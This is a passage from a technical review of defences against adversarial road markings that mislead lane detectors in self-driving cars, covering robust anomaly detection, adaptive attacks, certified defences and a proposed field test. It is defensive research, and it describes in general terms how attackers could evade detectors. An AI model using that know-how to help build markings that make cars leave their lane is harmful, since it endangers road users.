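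These studies concern image classifiers and small digital changes, so they do not prove that the same methods would work with road paint. One result on street scenes is more favourable to the defence. Xiao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of their crop check, which compares the labels of overlapping parts of an image, and reported that it still detected the attacks. The check picks its crops at random, so the attacker can't know in advance which ones it will compare. However, the attack covered the whole image, and Xiao and colleagues designed both the attack and the check.

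### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which may explain the repeated failures. Nobody knows how to build highly robust classifiers, so claims of highly robust detection deserve suspicion.

The proof starts with a system f that either gives an image a class or rejects it. Suppose f is robust up to a distance ε. This means that it accepts every clean image x and classifies it correctly, and that for any altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct class or rejects the image. The following procedure, g, never rejects anything:

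1. Take an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts.
3. Return the class that f gives to that image.

If the attacker moved the clean image x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within range and f accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but then

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

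Since f accepted x′ and x′ lies within ε of x, the class must be correct. The procedure g is therefore a classifier robust up to ε/2.

The argument has important limits. The search in step 2 would take an impractical amount of computation, so the proof does not rule out a detector that works in practice, even if every fast classifier remains fragile. The proof also halves the distance, which is why the title includes "nearly". Finally, it measures an attack by how much the pixel values change, whereas a marking can change a bounded area of the road a great deal.

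A similar argument applies to markings, however. Suppose a lane-detection system with an anomaly detector always either finds the correct lane or raises an alarm, even if an attacker repaints any two areas of a given size. Someone with an image containing one repainted area could try every possible repainting of one more area until the system accepts the result. The original road is among the candidates, and every candidate differs from it in at most two areas, so the accepted lane must be correct. A detector that reliably caught all pairs of markings could therefore be used to build a lane detector that no single marking could fool, though running it would take an enormous amount of computation. This version extends Tramèr's reasoning and applies only if the system also accepts every unmarked road.

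The proof's requirement does not apply to a detector that catches only some markings. A car might still benefit from a detector that stops careless attackers and forces skilled ones to use weaker patterns.

### Recent detectors under direct attack

Studies of OOD detection now often include attacks on the detector. The attacker usually makes tiny changes to every pixel to lower the anomaly scores of unfamiliar images, raise those of familiar ones, or both. A strong enough attack can reduce the AUROC to far below the chance level of 50%. At 0%, every unfamiliar image has a lower score than every familiar one.

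*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The main test on CIFAR-10 treated one of the ten classes as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. The results were averaged over all ten choices of familiar class. The attack took 1,000 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It reduced the AUROC from 93.1% to 0.0% without adversarial training, and from 87.4% to 70.2% with it.

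*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar from attacks that do the reverse. An adversarial marking needs only the first kind, but an attacker could use the second to cause false alarms until drivers switched the detector off. HALO trains a classifier to be uncertain about images that stand in for unfamiliar ones, and to keep its output stable when an attacker alters familiar or unfamiliar images.

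*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to road anomaly segmentation because its detector scores regions of an image and produces an anomaly map. The study tested it on photographs of industrial products and on medical scans. The attack tried to lower the score of every anomalous pixel and raise the score of every normal one.

| Detector | Test | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
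|---|---|---|---|
| RODEO's detector without adversarial training | One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| RODEO | One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | 87.4% | 70.2% |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 37.8% |
| RODEO | Industrial parts from MVTec AD | 61.5% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 against disguised CIFAR-100 images | 90.6% | 0.2% |
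| HALO | CIFAR-10 against disguised CIFAR-100 images | 83.4% | 67.5% |
| Ten earlier localisation methods | Anomaly maps, average of eight datasets | 91.0–97.7% | 3.9–13.6% |
| PatchGuard | Anomaly maps, average of eight datasets | 94.8% | 81.1% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes. When the attacker altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, HALO's AUROC on this pair fell to 48.9%, about chance.

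All of these tests are digital, and none uses road scenes. *HALO* mentions road markings only as part of an example of what a vehicle might treat as familiar. The comparison with a marking attack is also uncertain because the digital attacker controls every pixel exactly, whereas a marking affects only part of the road and must still work after printing. But a limit of 8/255 lets the digital attacker change each pixel by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stains on a dirty road patch are about that strong on average but reach 0.2, and a white line changes the road even more.

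The digital attacks only have to change the anomaly score, while a marking must also mislead the car. The steep fall in AUROC suggests that ordinary anomaly scores are easy to manipulate when the attacker has full access, but it does not show how much a marking would still affect steering if it also had to evade detection.

### Keeping the detector secret

A carmaker could try to keep its detector secret, as Maag and Fischer assume, but their simplest detector only compares the mean entropy to a threshold. An attacker with the segmentation network can compute the mean entropy exactly and has to guess only the threshold. The logistic regression detector has hidden weights, but an attacker could train a similar model on the same kind of data.

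Mirzaei and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, which does not use the detector's internal workings, to measure how much keeping those workings secret helps. Transformaly, an earlier detector, scored 98.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 62.9% under the black-box attack and 0.0% under the attack with full access. CSI, another earlier detector, fell from 94.3% to 43.1% under the black-box attack, which is below chance. Secrecy weakened the attacks considerably but did not make these detectors reliable. RODEO fell only from 87.4% to 85.6%, so secrecy worked best for a detector that already had adversarial training.

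Software is also difficult to keep secret when it is installed in cars that anyone can buy. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker buys or rents the same model and reverse-engineers it, which Tencent had already shown to be possible with Tesla Autopilot. OpenPilot's code is public. A carmaker could change the detector with each software update, so that a marking designed for one version might stop working on the next. Patches transfer poorly between segmentation networks, which offers some support for this idea, but dirty road patches often did transfer between versions of OpenPilot's lane detector.

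### Steps that have no gradient

Attack programs usually follow a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to get closer to the attacker's goal. Some detectors include steps without a useful gradient. Lis and colleagues, for example, reduce a street scene to a map with one class per pixel, then redraw the scene from that map. A small change to the image usually leaves the map the same, so a standard attack has no gradient showing how to change the pixels.

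The dirty road patch shows how an attacker can work around software that has no usable gradient. Sato and colleagues wanted to change the steering angle, but the software that computes it from the lane lines generally has no such gradient. They optimised the slope of the planned driving path instead, which changed the steering angle because the steering follows that path.

An attacker could look for a similar substitute in a detector, such as the class probabilities just before the class map. A system with several such steps could be harder to imitate, especially if it also made random choices. But this only makes the search harder, because a marking that misleads the car and gets a low anomaly score, if one exists, will work however the attacker found it.

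### Training against the attack

Adversarial training has the best experimental support of the responses, but it needs suitable examples. Nafez and colleagues retrained six earlier methods on attacked images, and the methods' localisation AUROC under attack was still only 8.8 to 23.6%. Some of these methods were trained without any anomalous images, so they could not learn how an attacker would disguise one.

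The examples should also lie close to the normal data. Mirzaei and colleagues show why with a simple model in which normal data form a bell curve around 0. A detector that learns to separate them from training outliers centred at a distance D puts its boundary at D/2. If the real anomalies are centred at a distance d in the same direction, and the attacker can shift each one by ε towards the normal data, the share of anomalies that the detector misses is

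Φ(D/2 − d + ε),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and distances are in standard deviations. With d = 4 and ε = 0.5, the detector misses 7% of attacked anomalies if D = 4, but 69% if D = 8. Distant training outliers leave a wide gap around the normal data in which an attacker can hide.

Their experiments fit this model. With general photographs as training outliers, the detector's AUROC under attack was 69.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3% on head CT scans. With generated outliers that resembled the scans, the AUROC on the scans rose to 68.6%. This suggests that training a road detector with pasted suitcases and giraffes will do little to help it detect a disguised marking, even if the training includes attacks. Suitable outliers would have to look almost like asphalt, paint or repairs.

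PatchGuard offers a possible way to make artificial anomalies for training. It distorts a rotated rectangle in a normal picture, so the anomaly's location is known exactly, and trains on both the distorted picture and attacked versions of it. An extra term in the training objective makes the network use more of the picture when it scores each region. On VisA, an industrial dataset, this term raised the localisation AUROC under attack from 72.1% to 85.2%. On asphalt, the same distortion might produce something like a strange road patch. But it might also produce something like an ordinary repair, and a detector trained to flag such patches would then cause false alarms in normal traffic.

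Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. ATOM, a detector that Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested, trains only against disguised outliers. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 49.8% when the attacker disguised outliers and 3.3% when the attacker altered the familiar images instead. A detector trained against faint changes to every pixel could therefore still fail on a large printed pattern, so it would need to be tested on such patterns too.

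### Provable limits

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee. OCSDF, one of the earlier methods in the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, limits how quickly its score s can change:

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

where δ is the change to the image x and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If an anomaly's score is 2 above the threshold, no change with a size below 2 can hide it, whatever method the attacker uses.

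The guarantee is little help against large changes. If a dirty road patch changes pixels by 0.033 on average across the 350,000 it can cover, the change has a size of about 20 or more, so the score would need a margin that large. Provable methods can also be less accurate. OCSDF had an AUROC of 57.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images, barely better than chance, and 22.9% under attack. The attack could make changes of size up to 1.7, evidently more than many images' margins.

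Such a guarantee is also weaker than what a car needs, because it only ensures that small changes can't hide a marking the detector already flags. An attacker can start from a completely different marking with a low score, such as a false lane line. A useful proof would have to cover every pattern in P that misleads the car, and this set is hard to describe mathematically.

### What the road takes away from the attacker

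An adversarial marking has to avoid triggering an alarm in frame after frame as the car approaches. If it has an independent 10% chance of triggering an alarm in each frame, it has a 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, chance of triggering none in 18 frames. At 20 frames per second, 18 frames last 0.9 seconds, about as long as a dirty road patch takes to push the car out of its lane. Real frames are far from independent, because a marking that gets a low score in one frame will usually get a low score in the next. Ordinary repairs would also get many chances to trigger a false alarm, so a car couldn't react to every flagged frame.

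Printing and lighting also make the anomaly score harder to predict. A design that scores just below the threshold digitally might exceed it if the printer makes the stains slightly too bright or the sun is low. The attacker would have to aim for a lower score to leave a margin, and fewer patterns would qualify. The printed segmentation attacks of Nesti and colleagues lost much of their strength outdoors.

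The dirty road patch, however, lost hardly any of its effect in the miniature test, whatever the lighting. Sato and colleagues also filmed it from 45 viewing angles, and the steering command was always at least 23.4 degrees to the left. Large, coarse stains seem to survive printing well. The test did not measure whether a low anomaly score also survives printing. Blur could raise the score by removing the fine detail that kept it low, or lower it by softening edges that would otherwise raise it.

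## What would a usable detector of adversarial markings require?

The hardest requirement to meet is probably a low false-alarm rate. Drivers regularly pass stains, repairs and painted lines, but most will never encounter an adversarial marking. Even a small error rate on ordinary road would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### From false regions to false alarms

At the loosest matching threshold on RoadObstacle21, maximised entropy produced the fewest false regions of the methods Chan and colleagues tested, with 151 in 327 images, or 0.46 per image. At that rate, a detector processing ten frames a second would produce about 16,600 false regions an hour.

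The rate on a real drive would differ. Successive frames show mostly the same road, so a tar seam that stays in view for three seconds could produce 30 false regions but only one event. The benchmark's detection threshold is also tuned for the best pixel-level F1 on images that all contain an obstacle. On roads that are almost always empty, an engineer would choose a higher threshold and accept more misses. However, the benchmark discards regions smaller than 50 pixels, so the real rate could be higher unless the car filtered them out too.

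Newer detectors do better, though published results rarely include counts of false regions. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that classifies whole segments instead of pixels. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the segments, and the detector compares each one with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. It reports an obstacle if the segment is closer to the obstacle examples, so nobody has to tune a threshold.

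On RoadObstacle21, obstacle pixels made up 81.9% of each reported region on average, compared with 62.6% for maximised entropy. A false region contains at most 25% obstacle pixels at the loosest matching threshold, so an average of 81.9% means that at most 24% of the regions were false. If the detector reported one correct region for each of the 388 obstacles, it raised at most 123 false alarms, or 0.38 per image. The true number could be much lower. On *Lost and Found*, which has smoother roads, the average was 95.9%, so at most 5.5% of the regions were false.

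However, the detector misses some small obstacles because SAM sometimes fails to outline them as separate segments. SAM might also fail to outline a faint stain. Even if it did outline one, the stain would probably resemble the examples of free road.

### How rare attacks change the meaning of an alarm

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common markings are:

P(marking | alarm) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

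Here π is the share of road stretches with an adversarial marking, t is the share of markings the detector catches, and f is the share of unmarked stretches where it raises an alarm.

*SentiNet* (2018), a patch defence for image classifiers, reports an average true positive rate of 96.22% and a true negative rate of 95.36%, so its false positive rate f is 4.64%. Suppose a road detector did equally well, made one decision for every 100 m of road, and met a marking in one stretch out of 100,000. That would be one marking every 10,000 km, which is surely too many. The driver would still get a false alarm every 2.2 km, and about 4,800 false alarms for each real one.

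For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, or one false alarm per 10,000 km. Driving that far at 100 km/h takes 100 hours, in which maximised entropy would produce nearly 1.7 million false regions at its benchmark rate.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what the car does after an alarm. One false alarm per 10,000 km might be acceptable if the car brakes hard in response, while one per hour might be tolerable if it only relies less on its lane lines for a few seconds. Shoeb and colleagues point out that their rule overestimates the probability of obstacles because it ignores how rare they are. They accept this for safety, which is reasonable when a missed obstacle could mean hitting a tree stump. Overestimating is harder to justify for adversarial markings, since harmless markings vastly outnumber them.

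### Requiring an alarm to persist

A detector could wait to raise an alarm until it has flagged the same piece of road in several consecutive frames. If random noise pushes a spot over the threshold in 10% of frames, independently, the chance of it doing so in any given five frames in a row is 1 in 100,000. A tar seam would still cause a false alarm, because it probably looks odd in every frame.

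A persistence check should work better against glare. A marking is fixed to the road, so the car's speed and the camera's height predict where it will appear next. With the *Lost and Found* camera at an assumed height of 1.2 m, a point 20 m ahead lies 138 rows below the horizon. After the car has driven 2 m, the point lies 153 rows below. A reflection of the sun on wet asphalt moves along with the car, so the detector could discard it. But the sunlit stripes of the Negative Shadow attack hardly move relative to the road, so they would pass the check, as paint would.

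Existing obstacle detectors use video to recover missed detections. *Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Road Obstacle Detection* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tracks a detected object into the next frame by optical flow, the apparent motion of points between two images. If the detector misses the object there, the method restores the detection. A marking detector could instead use the same tracking to count the frames in which it detects the same marking.

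*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) treats a break in consistency between video frames as the sign of a patch, then finds the responsible pixels and covers them in blocks of 20 by 20. A marking that comes into view gradually and bends the lane a little more in each frame might never cause such a break.

Waiting for five frames at ten per second also takes half a second, more than half the time a dirty road patch needs on average to push the car out of its lane. The detector would have to collect most of its confirmations before the patch begins to affect the steering, when the stains are still far away and small in the image.

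### Looking only where the lane is decided

A pattern on the opposite side of the road matters less than one between the car's own lane lines, so the detector could ignore much of the image. Wu and colleagues do something similar for obstacles. They build a map M from the training images, showing where roads and obstacles usually appear, and use it to add a location score to the detector's own score. The location score is −1 where M is below 0.15, which suppresses detections outside the road, and positive where M is 0.6 or more.

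For markings, the map should show how strongly each area influences the detected lane, rather than where cargo tends to lie. Engineers could measure this by altering small areas of ordinary road images and recording how far the planned path moves. Ignoring alarms outside the most important region would remove only two thirds of false alarms if that region covers a third of the road and false alarms are spread evenly. An attacker would also learn to place the marking just outside the region if it still has any influence there.

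### Checking whether the pattern changes the lane

The most useful filter may be to remove the flagged region and run the lane detector again. Let y(x) be the sideways position of the planned path at some distance ahead, and let x′ be the image after the car has replaced the region with plausible road. The system raises an alarm only if

|y(x) − y(x′)| > r,

where r might be 20 cm. Chalk, leaves and oil stains normally have no influence on the path, so they would pass without an alarm. The check thus adds the property that anomaly scores lack, whether the pattern affects the network's output.

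It has a weakness with paint, because real lane lines are supposed to influence the path and false ones do too. *Jujutsu* (2021), another defence for image classifiers, moves the suspicious region into a different picture and treats it as adversarial if that picture then gets the same prediction. That test would also flag a genuine lane line. Influence on the path is a reason to suspect a stain but not a line, so detecting false lines requires another check, such as a comparison with a map or with the paths of other cars.

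Removing the region also causes problems. If the car filled in an entire lane-wide repair, it would erase the real lines too, and the path would change even if the repair was harmless. The filling step would have to keep the lines and replace only the surface around them. A plain grey filling could leave sharp edges that look like new lines, while an inpainting network may copy the stains back from the surroundings. *Jujutsu* reports that masking alone often fails for classifiers as well.

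Suppose the region filter removes two thirds of the 16,600 false regions per hour, persistence removes 90% of the rest, and the influence check removes 99% of what remains. About 5.5 false alarms per hour would be left, which is close to tolerable for a mild response but about 550 times the stricter target. These percentages are invented, and the estimate holds only if the filters work independently.

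### Training on synthetic markings

Developers could train a detector on markings rather than rely on an object detector to respond to paint. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) does this for patches in general. An earlier version of the paper (2022) describes training on generated adversarial patches at random positions and sizes, with an exact mask for each. The network learns to estimate whether each pixel has been manipulated. The defence then enlarges the detected region by a few pixels and fills it with the mean pixel value.

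A version for roads could draw stains, false lines, stripes of light and colourful squares in correct perspective on ordinary street images. It would also need at least as many harmless counterexamples, such as repairs, tar seams, arrows and chalk drawings. Otherwise, the network could succeed by flagging everything drawn into the images.

The main risk is that the detector learns to recognise only the kinds of marking it was trained on. Xu and colleagues rely on patches being "highly textured" and unlike natural images, which is true of a colourful square but a poor description of a dirty road patch. Developers can measure this risk by leaving one kind of marking out of training at a time. For example, a detector trained on stains, squares and stripes of light should still find false lines. If it doesn't, it will probably also miss new kinds of attack.

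Some labels would contradict each other, because a harmless marking and an adversarial one can look nearly identical. For example, two white strips may differ only in position, and two stained road repairs may differ only in how they affect a particular lane detector. The marking detector therefore also needs information from the lane detector itself.

### Watching the network for unusually strong activity

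Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, use such information. Their defence, Z-Mask, relies on the observation that adversarial patches cause unusually large values inside a network. For each channel in several layers, it computes

z = (h − μ) / σ,

where h is the current value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on 500 clean images. It averages z over large windows and then over smaller ones, so that isolated peaks fade and connected areas remain.

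The early layers locate activity precisely, but they also respond to harmless things. The deeper layers respond mainly to patches but locate them less precisely. Z-Mask combines the two and covers the region in the image if the remaining activity exceeds a threshold. Training sets only eight numbers in this final step, which limits how much it can memorise particular patterns.

Rossolini and colleagues digitally added patches of 300 by 150, 400 by 200 and 600 by 300 pixels to Cityscapes images, covering 2.1 to 8.6% of the image. They scored only the pixels outside the patch. The largest patch reduced BiSeNet's mean intersection over union (mIoU) from 0.687 to 0.220, and Z-Mask restored it to 0.621. On clean images, Z-Mask lowered BiSeNet's mIoU by 0.003 and did not change that of the other two networks. Z-Mask detected every standard patch in these tests.

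They also tested printed patches, though only against object detectors. The AUROC was about 99%, but the patched photographs came from one dataset and the clean ones from another, so differences between the datasets may have made detection easier. Attackers who knew about the defence failed to make it perform worse than it had against ordinary patches. When their patches avoided detection, they no longer did any harm. However, these attackers combined avoiding detection and causing harm in a single weighted objective, and such attacks have proved too weak before.

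Z-Mask could run inside a convolutional lane detector, where it would respond to a marking's effect on that network. It is unknown whether the faint stains of a dirty road patch would cause enough activity for Z-Mask to detect them. It seems less likely to detect false white lines, because the clean images used to set μ and σ contain many real ones.

### A defence with a guarantee

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, offer what no threshold on an anomaly score can, a mathematical guarantee against every patch up to a chosen size. Their method, demasked smoothing, has a version that detects attacks:

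1. Cover the image with a vertical strip, and repeat with the strip in other positions, until any patch of the chosen size lies completely behind at least one strip.
2. Fill in each covered strip with an inpainting network.
3. Run the segmentation network on the original image and on every filled-in copy.
4. Mark a pixel as verified if all the results agree, and raise an alert for it otherwise.

If the strips are W″ pixels wide and the patch is at most W′ pixels wide, each strip can start W″ − W′ + 1 pixels after the previous one. An image 2,048 pixels wide needs ten strips, each 400 pixels wide, to guard against a patch 200 pixels wide.

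Suppose the method verifies a pixel in the clean image, and an attacker then adds a patch. In one copy of the image, a strip hides the patch completely, so that copy is unchanged by the attack and still gives the pixel its original label. If the patch changes the pixel's label in the full image, the labels no longer all agree, and the method raises an alert. This holds for any pattern, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

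A second version tries to recover the correct labels by majority vote. Each copy shows only some of the image's columns, chosen so that a patch can affect at most two copies. With at least five copies, a patch can't overturn a vote that is unanimous on the clean image.

| Defence | Patch size | Performance on clean images | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Mask on BiSeNet, Cityscapes | 2.1–8.6% of the image | mIoU 0.684, against 0.687 without it | mIoU 0.621 with the largest patch, against 0.220 without the defence | None |
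| Demasked smoothing, detection, ADE20K | Up to 1% | mIoU unchanged at 0.531, but false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels | 63.6% of pixels correct and certified | No patch of this size can change a certified pixel without an alert |
| Demasked smoothing, recovery, ADE20K | Up to 0.5% | mIoU 0.249 | 46.2% of pixels correct and certified | No patch of this size can change a certified pixel |
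| Anomaly segmentation | No defined limit | Depends on detector and threshold | No published test on adversarial road markings | None |

ADE20K contains general scenes with 150 classes, so the rows are not a ranking. The demasked smoothing figures come from BEiT-B, a transformer.

The guarantee fits small patches best. A colourful square one metre wide and 15 m ahead covers only 0.09% of the *Lost and Found* image. A 36 m dirty road patch that begins 7 m ahead is about 1,770 pixels wide at its near edge, so a vertical strip that hides it must cover at least 87% of the image. A horizontal strip would need about 330 of the 1,024 rows, but these contain nearly all of the visible lane, so the inpainting network would have to generate the lane lines from scratch and the copies would differ on ordinary roads too.

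Another problem is that the guarantee covers segmentation labels, which a dirty road patch may leave correct. Demasked smoothing would have to compare detected lanes instead. Certified detection is also slow, taking about two hours for 2,000 images on five graphics cards, or 3.6 seconds per image.

### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether anomaly segmentation detects adversarial markings by placing adversarial and harmless markings on the same closed roads. Each adversarial marking needs a harmless counterpart that looks much the same, to isolate the pattern's effect on the lane detector.

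| Adversarial marking | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | The same patch with its stains rearranged |
| False white line | A line of the same paint in a legitimate position |
| Stripes of sunlight | Stripes of the same width and brightness across the lane |
| Colourful square | The same square cut into blocks and shuffled |

The researchers would first run the lane system on both versions to confirm that only the adversarial one bends the path. They would print the patches at full size and film all the markings from a moving car in dry, wet and low-sun conditions. Annotators would label each pixel as adversarial marking, harmless marking, real obstacle or plain road, because a benchmark with a single "not obstacle" label can't show which flat patterns a detector flags.

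The threshold should be set on separate recordings of ordinary driving and then kept fixed. Detectors should be compared at the same number of false alarms per hour, so that none scores better simply by flagging more. The recordings must be long enough to verify the target false alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently at a rate λ per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is exp(−λd). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10,000 km, a team needs 30,000 km without a false alarm. For a target of one per hour, three hours without a false alarm are enough, though they should include many kinds of road.

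Measuring a detection rate requires enough distinct markings, because repeated drives over the same marking are not independent. If a detector catches 59 out of 59 randomly chosen markings, its true detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If it catches 10 out of 10, the lower bound at the same confidence is only 74%.

One group of attackers would design markings without knowing about the detector. A second would have full access to it, including the persistence rule and the influence check, and would make several attempts with different methods. A third could see only the detector's output. The adaptive designs must also be printed and filmed.

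The main result should be the share of runs in which the car leaves its lane and no alarm came early enough to prevent it. This measure doesn't credit the attacker for a harmless marking that gets a low anomaly score, or for a harmful one that the detector catches in time. The same runs could also test the lane detector's own confidence and Z-Mask, to show whether a separate anomaly segmenter adds anything to them.

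If a detector flags adversarial and harmless markings equally often, it responds only to appearance, and its value depends on the influence check. If it flags the adversarial ones more often, it is detecting something related to the attack. Testing it against the adaptive attackers would then show how easily a new design can remove that signal.
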